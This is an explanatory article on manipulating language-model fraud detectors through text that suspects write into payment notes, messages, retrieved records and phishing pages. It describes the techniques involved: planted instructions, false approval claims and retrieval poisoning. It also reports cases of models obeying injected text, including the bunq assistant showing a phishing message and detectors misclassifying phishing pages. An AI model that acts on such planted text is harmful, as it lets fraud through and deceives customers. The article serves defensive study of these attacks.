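# Manipulating language-model fraud detection through text injected into transactions

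## How language models are used to find fraud, and whose text they read

Payment fraud detection means deciding whether a payment, or a message asking for one, is part of a theft. Banks have mostly relied on fixed rules and on statistical models that turn the details of a transaction into a risk score. More recently, banks, payment firms and researchers have added large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. A language model can process material that a scoring model mostly leaves out, such as the note sent with a transfer, a complaint the customer typed into a chat window, or an analyst's comments on an earlier case. Some of that text comes from the people under suspicion. A fraudster who guesses that a language model will process it has a reason to write it to influence the model, and may be able to change the outcome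 without tampering with the bank's software.

### A decision about rare events

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a fraud system gives each payment a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with two thresholds. The bank automatically approves a payment if its score is at or below the lower threshold, blocks it if the score is at or above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a human analyst. Automatic decisions can result in missed fraud or false alarms. Deng measures these errors separately, as the probability that an approved payment is fraudulent and the probability that a blocked one is legitimate, and lets the bank set a different limit for each.

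Fraud is also very rare. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB), found that about 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, or 0.015%. The share was 0.002% for credit transfers, in which a customer tells a bank to send money to another account.

At those rates even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags one legitimate payment in a thousand. Among a million card payments at the European rate, it would catch about 138 of 154 frauds and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly seven alerts in eight would concern innocent customers. Among a million credit transfers, it would catch 18 frauds in more than a thousand alerts. Much of the appeal of a language model is that it can read these cases and close the harmless ones,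 which somebody would otherwise have to do. Manipulating the model could work for the same reason, because most alerts are harmless and one more closed case attracts little notice.

The label that marks a case as fraudulent or legitimate arrives late. Banks learn it from investigations, customers' complaints and chargebacks, which are payment reversals that cardholders request through their bank. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay on a working card system. Investigators had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most of the rest took a week to ten days. Some frauds are discovered only when a cardholder reports them weeks later.

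Fraud labels arrive late, which limits what a bank can know about its own system. Deng proves a simple version of this. The payments a bank is approving now have no labels yet, so the data it holds is consistent with all of them being legitimate and with all of them being fraudulent. The bank would act identically in either case. No calculation on past labels can therefore guarantee today's error rate unless the bank also assumes something about how fast fraud changes. That assumption may not cover a manipulation that has just started working, and complaints may take days to reveal it.

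Where a language model can be used depends on how quickly the check must finish. Nguyen and colleagues describe a check that must finish within about a hundred milliseconds, while the payment is in progress, and a slower review afterwards that can use more context and involve people. The slower review is the more natural place for a language model. There it may label a case, explain it or gather evidence for an analyst, which are three of the roles that Gabani (2026) lists in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*. A system's verdict is its output on a case, whether that is a fraud label, a risk score or a recommendation to escalate or close the case.

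### What the model receives

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text. In a fraud system, the sequence typically begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on the task and the form of the answer. The payment under review comes next, often as a list of field names and values, and other records may follow it. The model writes its answer by repeatedly calculating a likely next token and adding it to the sequence. Headings and field names may show a human reader where the instructions stop and the data start, but the model receives them as more tokens in the same sequence, and anyone who can write into a field can imitate them.

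Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a web form and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can lower the risk by marking which passages are data and training models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but he doubts that any such measure will remove it as completely as separating commands from data did for databases.

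His example is a recruiter's system that scores job applications. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve the application, and the model follows it. A fraud reviewer is in much the same position, since both must read text written by the person they are assessing. Discarding the text would solve the problem but lose evidence, because a strange payment note is sometimes the best clue in the case.

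Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model doesn't treat it as the untrusted data it is. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no direct access to the system and leaves the text where the system will later pick it up. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists emails, customer feedback forms and uploaded documents as routes for injected text, and biased fraud assessment as one possible result.

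A reviewer can also learn little from a payment on its own. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the strongest sign of a fraudulent transaction is a departure from the cardholder's habits, which is why older systems compute summaries such as the total spent in one country over the past 24 hours. A language model can receive the earlier records themselves. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a retrieval store, a collection of past transactions, cases or documents, and places the most relevant entries in the model's input. FinFRE-RAG, a research system for fraud detection, works this way. The model can then compare the payment with facts that were absent from its training, and an analyst can inspect the same records. But each retrieved record adds its own free text to the input, so a system that reviews one payment and retrieves ten others may be reading notes from eleven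 senders.

### One payment, field by field

How much text a suspect can write in a payment depends on the field. A SEPA credit transfer, the standard euro bank transfer in Europe, is a good example because its rules are public. The table follows the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook* (2024) where it applies, and adds the merchant name, which is a card payment field.

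| Field | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Sender | Sender's bank, against the available funds; the ledger then holds the sum that moved |
| Date and time | Sender may request a date; banks record when they act | The banks' own systems |
| Sender's account number | Sender or sender's bank | Sender's bank, which holds the account |
| Sender's name | Sender or sender's bank | Sender's bank, against its customer records |
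| Payee's account number | Sender | Payee's bank, which returns payments to accounts that do not exist |
| Payee's name | Sender | Sender's bank, which must offer a check of the payee |
| Merchant name (cards) | Merchant or its payment processor | Merchant's bank, mainly when it takes the merchant on |
| Sender's own payment reference | Sender | Nobody checks its meaning |
| Reference text | Sender | Nobody checks whether it is true |

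Banks check names because the law requires it. In Britain, the chapter *Obligations on Payment Service Providers* requires the sender's bank to verify the sender's details before it transfers funds. In the EU, the sender's bank must also offer to check the payee before the sender authorises the transfer, under Better Regulation's *Article 5c Verification of the payee in the case of credit transfers* (2024). These checks link a name to an account, but an attacker can still choose the name, for instance when registering a company, so even a verified name field can contain the attacker's words.

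Controls are much weaker on the reference text, which is the memo, description or remittance line sent with a payment. The European Payments Council allows up to 140 characters, either as a structured reference to an invoice or as free text. It recommends that the sender's bank check that a structured reference is correct, but EACT, the European association of corporate treasurers, warns that banks will not check the validity of free-text references. A sender can therefore name an invoice, contract or approval that does not exist, and the payment will still go through.

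The European Payments Council requires every institution in the payment chain to forward the payment's text "in full and without alteration", and the payee's bank to deliver it to the payee in the same state. The rule protects businesses that use software to match incoming payments to invoices. It concerns delivery to the payee, so a bank can still decide how much of the text to give its own fraud model, and in what form.

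The limits on permitted characters offer some protection, but not much. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Customer-to-PSP Implementation Guidelines* (2024), in force since October 2025, require every bank to support the unaccented Latin letters, the digits, the space and a short list of punctuation marks. The list omits curly braces and angle brackets, which programmers often use to mark off structured data. But the underlying message standard, ISO 20022, permits the full range of the world's scripts, and banks can agree among themselves to support more than the minimum. Even with the minimum set, 140 characters are enough for a complete English sentence.

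The sender of a fraudulent payment can be the victim. The EBA and ECB found that 71% of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, by number, came from manipulation of the payer, in which the fraudster persuades the account's owner to send the money. The victim then types the reference text, possibly at the fraudster's dictation. A fraudster who has taken over an account writes the text directly. Text can also be planted without any theft, because anyone who knows an account number can send that account a small payment with a note attached. The note stays in the account's history, where a later search may find it.

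### Messages, chats and blockchains

In other channels the suspect may write everything the model has to judge. Mobile-money customers in Mozambique, who pay and receive money by phone, get fraudulent text messages alongside genuine ones. In *MOZ-Smishing*, Ali, Saide and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds from users, labelled them and tested how well language models could distinguish them using instructions and a few examples in the input, without task-specific training. The fraudster writes the whole of a fraudulent message, including any name it claims to come from. Bank text messages raise the same difficulty, because the telephone network can add details about the sender but the text itself is not evidence of who wrote it.

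In a chat with support staff, the customer describes a disputed payment and may attach documents, while the employee adds questions and notes. If the transcript later goes into a case file as one block of text, a model may have trouble telling what the employee established from what the customer claimed.

On public blockchains, strangers can add text to anyone's record. Ethereum, a shared ledger that runs programs as well as payments, gives each transaction an input field for those programs, and senders also use it for notes. *Talking Transactions* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 867,140 transactions with informative text up to February 2024, about half of them containing only items such as links and wallet addresses. Around 80% of the distinct messages were shorter than 100 bytes, close to the size of a bank's reference text. The messages are permanent and unmoderated. After a thief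 took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the public sent over 4,100 messages to the thief's address, some from angry victims and some from people who wanted a share. If an investigator uses a model to read that address's history, the model's input includes all of these messages.

### What the attacker wants and can do

Manipulation through such text takes three main forms:

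- A fabricated record is text inside one record's free-text field that the model reads as a separate, genuine record or as a trusted field.
- An instruction is planted text that the model takes for a command, while a false claim is an untrue statement, for example that the bank already approved the payment, which the model accepts as evidence.
- A planted record is a real entry in the retrieval store that an attacker caused to exist so that the system would retrieve it later.

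The attacker usually wants the model to judge the activity harmless, so that a payment goes through or a case closes. Some might instead want to get an innocent account blocked or overwhelm analysts with alerts. Attackers are usually assumed to have roughly the powers of a customer. They can open accounts, send payments and write messages over weeks, but they cannot edit the bank's authoritative ledger (the system of record) or the system prompt. Often the only sign of the verdict they see is whether the money arrived. Because attackers cannot edit the ledger, defenders can check it for any transaction mentioned in a memo field, and one that exists only in the memo will have no matching entry.

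Researchers have published few direct attacks on payment-fraud detectors, and Gabani's survey found little published evidence of any kind on fraud at banks. Much of the evidence on these attacks therefore comes from similar settings, such as phishing detectors, security logs and email agents, where a model must also judge text that an attacker may have written.

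## Why the verdict depends on the records retrieved

A language model that receives only a single payment has to judge it from training alone. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) tested six models this way in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* and found them little better than chance at spotting fraud. The same models improved sharply when the researchers' system, FinFRE-RAG, gave them 20 similar past transactions for comparison.

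### From a table to twenty examples

Banks store transactions as tables, with a column for each feature, such as the amount or the type of card. A real table may have hundreds of columns, most of which would only add noise to a language model's input, so FinFRE-RAG selects features and rescales the numeric ones in advance. Tan and colleagues train a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on past transactions with known labels. They use it to rank the features by how much they help predict fraud, and keep the top ten. For each numeric feature, they then subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which puts dollars and counts of cards on a common scale.

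When a payment arrives, the system first keeps only the past transactions that match it on the most important category, for example credit or debit card. It adds a match on the next category, and continues until another requirement would leave nothing. It then ranks the remaining transactions by cosine similarity:

$$s(x, x_q) = \frac{z(x) \cdot z(x_q)}{\lVert z(x) \rVert \, \lVert z(x_q) \rVert}$$

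Here $x_q$ is the payment under review, $x$ is a past transaction, and $z$ gives the list of rescaled numbers for each. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results; the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the pattern of a transaction's departures from the average, not their overall size. If the payment has rescaled values of (2, 1), a past transaction at (4, 2) scores 1, although it is twice as far from the average, and one at (1, 2) scores 0.8.

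Software turns each of the 20 highest-scoring transactions into a short description followed by its true label, either "It is a fraud" or "It is not a fraud". The payment under review comes last, in the same form but without a label. The model replies with a score from 1 to 5 and a brief explanation. A score of 4 or 5 counts as a fraud verdict.

### What the examples are worth

Plain accuracy is useless when fraud is rare, because a detector that approved everything would almost always be right. Tan and colleagues rely mainly on F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged transactions that really are fraudulent, with recall, the share of frauds that the detector flags:

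$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. With retrieval, Google's Gemma 3-12B had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.93 on one dataset, which gives an F1 of 0.79.

The researchers used four public datasets. They drew 8,000 transactions from each for testing and 2,000 for tuning, preserving the original share of fraud, and used the rest as the retrieval store. They chose language models with downloadable weights, since banks often have to keep customer data in-house, and compared them with three models built for tabular data: a random forest, XGBoost and TabM. The table gives the F1 scores.

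| Dataset | Share of fraud | Gemma 3-12B alone | Gemma 3-12B with examples | Best language model with examples | Best tabular model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF (real card payments, 2013) | 0.172% | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| CCFRAUD (simulated) | 5.98% | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| IEEE-CIS (real transactions) | 3.5% | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| PAYSIM (simulated mobile money) | 0.13% | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

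Without examples, the models were close to guessing. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.14 on CCFRAUD and from 0.01 to 0.08 on IEEE-CIS, while flagging every transaction would have scored 0.11 and 0.07. Gemma 3-12B caught every fraud in PAYSIM, but only by flagging so many legitimate payments that its precision rounded to zero. On IEEE-CIS it made the opposite error, catching only 1% of the frauds.

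The two largest gains rest on very few cases. The PAYSIM test set contained 13 frauds, and the fraud rate in CCF implies about 14, so catching one more fraud raises recall by seven or eight percentage points. PAYSIM also includes account balances that reveal which transactions are fraudulent, and Tan and colleagues advise caution about its results. The other two datasets provide stronger evidence. Their fraud rates imply several hundred test frauds in CCFRAUD and nearly 300 in IEEE-CIS, and the gains there were still large. However, retrieval did not make every model effective. Qwen3-Next-80B, the larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached only 0.08 on CCF.

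The best tabular model outperformed the language models on all four datasets. Gemma with examples beat the random forest and XGBoost on CCFRAUD but lost to TabM, a neural network for tables. The language models date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The tabular models were also limited, because they had far less data about each customer than banks' own systems use.

### The labels of similar cases

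The PAYSIM results also show how the models use the retrieved examples to reach a verdict. For 11 of the 13 test frauds, every retrieved transaction was fraudulent, and for the other two, every one was legitimate. All six language models had a recall of 0.85, or 11 out of 13. Tan and colleagues attribute the identical recall to the models' tendency to follow the majority label, which they call a weakness of their method. Gemma relied heavily on the proportion of frauds among the examples. Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B also considered differences between the payment and each example, but this did not change how many PAYSIM frauds they caught.

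Tan and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent purchase of about $12. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS-20B scored it 2 because the amount was small and the buyer used a common email provider and an ordinary credit card. Adding retrieved examples raised the same purchase's score to 4, across the threshold, because most of the similar purchases with a Gmail address and a credit card had been frauds.

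In that case retrieval corrected the verdict, but misleading examples can also make a correct verdict wrong. Anyone who influences which cases the search returns, or how the bank has labelled them, influences the verdict. Tan and colleagues did not attack their own system, but they recommend testing such systems for prompt injection and retrieval poisoning (corrupting the retrieval store).

FinFRE-RAG offers few openings for injected instructions. Its prompts contain amounts, balances, counts, card types and codes, and the closest they come to free text is an email domain or an account identifier. An instruction in a payment's reference text would never reach the model. FinFRE-RAG is more exposed to planted records, because a customer can choose the amount, timing and recipient of a real payment that a later search may retrieve.

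A bank could avoid retrieved examples by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the bank's own labelled transactions. On IEEE-CIS, three fine-tuned models scored between 0.40 and 0.52, well below the 0.59 to 0.62 achieved with retrieval. On CCFRAUD, two of the three did better with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models gave only a yes or no, so the bank would lose the explanation, which is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

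### Detectors that read more text

With scam messages, the text is most of the evidence. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) describes a detector that uses a language model twice. The model first extracts the message's features, including its intent, tone and urgency, what it asks the recipient to do, and whom it mentions. Software uses these features to search databases of confirmed scams, company policies and reference material. The model then assesses the message alongside the search results and returns a score with an explanation.

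In a preliminary test, Chan and Chan gave ChatGPT-4 a mixture of synthetic scam messages and legitimate ones. The retrieval store held confirmed scam messages, which a separate ChatGPT-4 session had labelled with warning signs such as fake links and urgent language. Retrieval mainly reduced false alarms, which fell from 17.2% of legitimate messages to 3.5%, while missed scams fell from 7.3% to 5.8%.

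A scammer has more influence here than in FinFRE-RAG, because the system both judges the message and uses it to search for evidence. Wording that changes the extracted features also changes which evidence is retrieved. Chan and Chan see it as an advantage that new entries in the store affect decisions immediately, without retraining. This is useful when a new scam appears, but a false entry would take effect just as quickly, so the benefit depends on someone checking entries before they are added.

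In *FAA Framework* (Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues, 2025), the model decides what to retrieve. The "fraud analyst assistant", built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, starts with a transaction number. At each step it plans a line of inquiry, writes and runs code to query the transaction database or draw a chart, and interprets the result. Once it has enough evidence, one agent (a language model with a particular job) writes a report, and another gives a verdict based on it.

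The researchers ran 500 investigations, half of them on fraudulent transactions, using two synthetic card datasets. The investigations took about seven steps on average and reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.99. In a separate check without investigation, GPT-4o classified only 29 of 50 transactions correctly and caught 6 of 25 frauds. As with FinFRE-RAG, most of the performance came from the evidence gathered during the investigations.

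Testing on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments makes the results look better than they would in a bank. On Sparkov, one of the two datasets, the published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 2.4% of legitimate transactions. If only one alert in eight were a real fraud, as in the earlier card example, about one in seven of the system's fraud verdicts would be wrong.

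The most telling result about manipulation was accidental. Most merchant names in Sparkov contained the word "fraud", and the model classified every case as fraudulent until Shuster and colleagues deleted the word. This is direct evidence from card records that a text field, here one that merchants fill in themselves, can override the amount, place and time of a purchase, even without a deliberate attack. The error produced false alarms, and the researchers did not test whether a reassuring word would make the model miss fraud.

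In the FAA framework, each step also adds its findings to the input for the next, and the agent that gives the verdict works from the report without going back to the database. If a misleading name distorts an early finding, the last agent may have no sign that anything is wrong. Gabani notes that the published evaluation did not cover robustness to attack.

### Whether the model should decide

In *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for letting a language model give the verdict. They say standard fraud models cannot interpret customer names, email and shipping addresses or product descriptions, which often contain clues. They used reinforcement learning to train models on real orders from a Chinese payment company. The model wrote several analyses of each order, each ending in a verdict, and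 training made it more likely to produce analyses whose verdicts matched the true label. The method needs only labels showing which orders were fraudulent, so no expert has to write out the reasoning. Lin and colleagues report substantial gains in F1 on orders that were not in the training data.

The prompt instructs the model to list signs of risk and signs of trust, weigh them and answer true or false. In one example, the model flagged an order partly because its email address had appeared on three cancelled orders that used a different card. This evidence is strong because it comes from the order history. But the model also looks for signs of trust in several fields that customers write. Training may teach it to discount reassuring details that fraudsters faked in the training data, but it protects much less against fakes they have not yet tried.

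Tan and colleagues describe the model's output as decision support, warn against fully autonomous blocking and want mandatory human review where the stakes are high. Speed is another obstacle. With examples, but not counting the time to search for them, Gemma 3-12B took 1.2 to 1.4 seconds per transaction and Qwen3-14B took 10.6 to 13.8 seconds, far too long to check a card payment in progress. Gabani's survey likewise concludes that published results support trying language models first on stored transactions, or on selected cases after a faster model has scored them. None of the 18 fraud studies in the survey reported calibration, such as whether payments with a stated 80% risk turn out to be fraudulent about 80% of the time.

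The language model has a smaller role still in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026). A model based on decision trees produces the risk score, and ordinary code retrieves similar past transactions and prepares figures on how much each feature contributed to the score. The language model only explains to an analyst why similar payments received different scores, and another program checks the explanation against the recorded evidence before the analyst sees it. Text planted in a transaction could therefore affect the explanation, but not the score.

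A bad explanation could persuade an analyst to close the wrong case. An explanation can also read well without reflecting what led the model to its verdict. Gabani cites research in which models' accounts of their own answers differed sharply from statistical estimates of what had driven those answers. One anti-money-laundering triage system addresses this problem with counterfactual checks, which test whether changing the evidence changes the verdict.

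The British bank Monzo already has a compromise in live use, according to its *Combining generative AI and predictive modelling to fight financial crime*. When its statistical models find a high risk of fraud, the bank interrupts the payment and asks the customer what it is for. The customer may also send an invoice, a screenshot or a voice note. A language model turns this material into structured ratings, for example of how coherent the explanation is and whether the evidence is relevant. A statistical model uses the ratings to estimate the probability of fraud, and the system combines that estimate with the earlier one. The payment then goes ahead or goes to an investigator, and all this takes less than ten seconds.

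Monzo does not ask the language model whether a payment is fraudulent, because it finds such models poor at giving well-calibrated estimates. It reports preventing over 20% more authorised fraud, in which the account's owner makes the payment, while sending fewer legitimate payments to human reviewers. These figures are Monzo's own, from an article also meant to recruit engineers, and the bank deliberately left out details that fraudsters could use.

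Even in this arrangement, a customer who invents a coherent story may earn good ratings and so lower the estimated risk. The story cannot change the first estimate, which the bank made before asking any questions. The damage it can do therefore depends on how much good ratings can offset a suspicious transaction in the combined score.

Some vendors would replace general-purpose language models. In American Banker's *Seeking better results, FICO launches bank-specific AI models*, Scott Zoldi, chief analytics officer of the credit-score company FICO, criticised banks for taking a model whose training data they do not know and adding retrieval tools to get sensible decisions. He also argued for specialised models in a TechRadar opinion piece, *The case for purpose-built generative AI in fraud prevention* (2026). FICO sells two smaller alternatives for financial firms, one for language and one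 for patterns in transactions. The trials it described to American Banker concerned lending and compliance, not fraud. In the same article, a Forrester Research analyst praised the approach but expected such models to lag behind the leading general ones in abilities such as reasoning. Visa markets models trained on transactions instead of words as an addition to existing fraud defences.

The vendors may be right about scoring despite their commercial interest. Tan and colleagues, who had no such product to sell, found that the best tabular model beat every language model on all four datasets they tested. A scoring model that never receives free text also cannot follow an instruction hidden in it, although an attacker still chooses which payments to make. But the model would miss the customer's explanation and the supporting documents, which Monzo says have helped it stop more fraud.

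## Instructions and false claims in the text under review

A sender can mislead a fraud-detection model through a payment's reference text. The text might contain an instruction to close the case, which is instruction injection, or a false claim that the bank's fraud team cleared the payment yesterday. A model that accepts the false claim reaches the wrong verdict even though it has treated the text as data, as its operator wanted.

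A model can wrongly close a fraud case because it follows a planted command or because it accepts a false claim as true, and the two failures need different defences. Security researchers have concentrated on planted commands, but experiments on phishing pages and security logs suggest that recent models resist blunt commands better than plausible lies.

### Why a defence against commands can miss a lie

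*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with two advertisements for airline tickets, both aimed at a model that shops for a user. Each offers tickets for £100. One adds an order to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, and the other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The model may buy from either seller, but only the first advertisement contains a command. The second is an attack only if the seller is lying, and its wording would be the same if the seller were honest. The same is true of a payment note that refers to an approved invoice.

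Defences against injection generally look for commands. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs in the context of criminal investigations, where examiners now use language models to read seized devices. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from the operator's instructions. Its developers cut the success rate of injected instructions from over 50% to below 2%, but noted that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. DataSentinel gives a model a test instruction along with the suspect text and raises an alarm if the text stops the model from following that instruction. A false claim does not ask the model to do anything, so the model still follows the test instruction and DataSentinel raises no alarm. The paper concludes that current defences largely miss such claims.

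Better filters do not remove the problem. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a four-stage filter that caught 83.2% of indirect injections while flagging only 1.5% of harmless texts full of suspicious words. The researchers then attacked the system behind it with ordinary false statements, which gave the filter no payload to find. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly reports, from experience with ChatGPT, that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through trust and pretence. It adds that a filter that tries to stop them has to detect lies, often without the necessary context.

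*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that a model's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data, and should stay the same when an attacker adds irrelevant material. This rule excludes an injected order to close the case, because a suspect's wishes have no bearing on whether a payment is fraudulent. It does not exclude a false claim that the bank already approved the payment, because prior approval is among the most relevant facts a reviewer could have. The text alone cannot show whether such a claim is true.

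Real attacks often combine instructions with false claims. OpenAI gives the example of an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting. It contained a false claim that the recipient's AI assistant had full authorisation and an instruction to send employee data to an outside address. The attack worked in half of the tests with one user request. The false claim made the instruction look legitimate, so a defence against either element alone might have helped.

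### How readily models accept false claims

Schlichtkrull measured this with 19 models and 60 invented scenarios. In each scenario, a model researching a question for a user received a misleading document from a search and had to decide whether to include it in its summary. Without other help, the models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the misleading documents. A fact-check reduced this to between 3.3% and 76.7%. A warning about the source reduced it further than the fact-check did for all 19 models, and with both, 18 models included 10% or less.

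Including a document in a summary is a much smaller step than releasing a payment, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The high starting rates also count less against the models because the scenarios were fictional and the models had little information besides the document. The effect of the source warning is more useful to a bank, because a fraud system can usually identify who wrote each field of a payment, even when it cannot verify what the field says.

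However, Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Thornton in which planted comments saying the code had already been audited did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it for security flaws. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) adds that the same experiment still recorded 28 individual flaws that a model missed because of a comment. It also reports that RepoAudit, a code-checking tool, dropped a real flaw in one run out of three after someone planted a reassuring comment.

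A likely reason for the weak average effect is that the model could read the code. If a comment calls an unsafe function safe, a competent model can examine the function and see that the comment is false. Someone reviewing a payment often has nothing comparable to check. If the note refers to an approval by telephone, the amount and account numbers do not contradict it, so the model can reject the claim only on general suspicion or by finding the relevant record.

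*Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models with access to software tools in simulated tasks sometimes acted on false notices they had explicitly called untrustworthy. Warning the models in advance only partly protected them. A fraud-detection model may therefore criticise a payment note in its explanation even though the note influenced its verdict.

### A two-cent transfer at bunq

The most direct evidence from a bank comes from a test of a customer assistant. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, tested the assistant in the app of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The assistant answers questions about the customer's account.

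The testers sent €0.02 to the target account and wrote the attack into the transaction description, which required no access to the customer's phone. When the customer asked an ordinary question, such as what the recent transactions were, the assistant fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and put them in the model's input. The model followed the instructions in the description and showed the customer a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's app and could mention the customer's real transactions, so it would have been far more convincing than an email from a stranger.

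Bunq's existing filters missed the attack because, Vissers and Van hamme explain, the description looked like normal transaction data on its own. A filter caught a crude injection with high confidence, but the more careful text became dangerous only after the assistant had retrieved it and written an answer from it. Blue41 and bunq discussed giving the model fewer untrusted fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in answers and watching for unusual output. After bunq put fixes in place, the two companies tested them together and found that they resolved the vulnerability.

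The only source for this case is Blue41, which sells software that monitors AI assistants and promotes that approach in its account. The account gives no success rate, so we can't tell whether the attack worked every time or once in fifty attempts. The attack also aimed to make an assistant deceive a customer, not to change a fraud detector's judgment of a case.

Even so, the bunq test showed that a stranger could use a tiny payment to put text into a bank model's input and have the model act on it. A fraud-review model that fetches an account's recent history would retrieve the same text. The test does not show whether persuading that model to lower a risk score would be harder or easier than getting the bank's model to produce a phishing message.

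### Phishing pages that address the detector

Phishing detection is closer to fraud review, because the model classifies material that the suspect wrote. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested whether text planted in a phishing page could change the model's verdict. They imitated the login pages of ten often-impersonated brands, including Amazon and Microsoft, and made 2,000 altered versions by planting each of 25 messages in each of eight places, such as the page title, hidden comments in the code and tiny text at the foot of the page. Four models were each given a page's source code, screenshot and web address, and were asked to classify the page as phishing or not.

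The pages should have been easy to identify because their addresses were strings of random letters, which no real brand would use. Every model correctly identified every unaltered page in five rounds of checks. This control matters because language models make many mistakes even without an attack. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu et al., 2026) found that models missed up to 18.8% of ordinary scam messages. Here, nearly all the failures can be attributed to the planted text.

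Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to return a valid verdict of phishing, whether it gave a wrong verdict, refused to answer or answered in a format the next program could not read. The table shows attack success under a simple prompt, under a longer prompt with detailed advice on spotting phishing, and under their own defence, InjectDefuser. The last two columns show InjectDefuser's results on real phishing pages and its effect on false alarms.

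| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | InjectDefuser on real pages | False alarms, simple prompt to InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 1.6% to 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 25.8% | 5.2% to 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 2.0% to 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 20.4% | 6.5% to 25.2% |

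The planted messages used five techniques. Some claimed that the page had a legitimate purpose, such as security training at a university. Others gave the model a different role, were meant to provoke a refusal, asked for the answer in an unusable format, or set pointless tasks to exhaust the model. False claims of a legitimate purpose worked best overall, succeeding under the simple prompt on 58.3% of attempts against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. The models accepted these claims despite obvious signs of phishing. Koide and colleagues class the claims as prompt injection, but a statement about why a page exists need not contain any command.

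The success rates combine refusals, unreadable answers and false verdicts, and the difference matters to a bank. If its system sends every refusal and unreadable answer to an analyst, those attacks would create extra work for staff but gain the fraudster nothing. A system that lets the payment through when the model fails to answer would help the fraudster as much as a false verdict does. In a well-designed system, the claims of legitimate purpose are the greater worry because they produce a wrong answer that looks normal.

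### What InjectDefuser changes

The first of InjectDefuser's three parts is a stricter prompt. Software encloses the page between markers that contain an unpredictable identifier, so an attacker cannot easily write a fake closing marker. It also splits the web address into its components to expose a suspicious domain. The prompt tells the model to ignore any directions in the page and to be wary of claims about education or research. Most injection defences do not try to counter false claims, as this last instruction does.

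In the second part, software guesses the brand from fields such as the page title, looks up the brand's genuine domains in a trusted list and adds them to the input, so that the model can compare them with the domain it is checking. An attacker writes the title and can therefore partly influence which brand the software looks up, but cannot edit the list. The third part checks the model's answer against a fixed format, repairs small errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation.

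With this defence, GPT-5 failed on only 5 of the 2,000 pages, while Llama 4 still failed on more than half. The defence therefore made GPT-5 reliable enough for a bank to use, but not Llama 4.

Koide and colleagues also altered 25 real phishing pages that all four models had recognised, using three of the five techniques in three places on each page. GPT-5 with InjectDefuser failed on 8.9% of the 225 altered versions, or about 20. The two tests are hard to compare directly because the real pages carried a narrower set of messages, which included the strongest technique. But they show that 0.3% was not a reliable estimate of the risk outside the laboratory.

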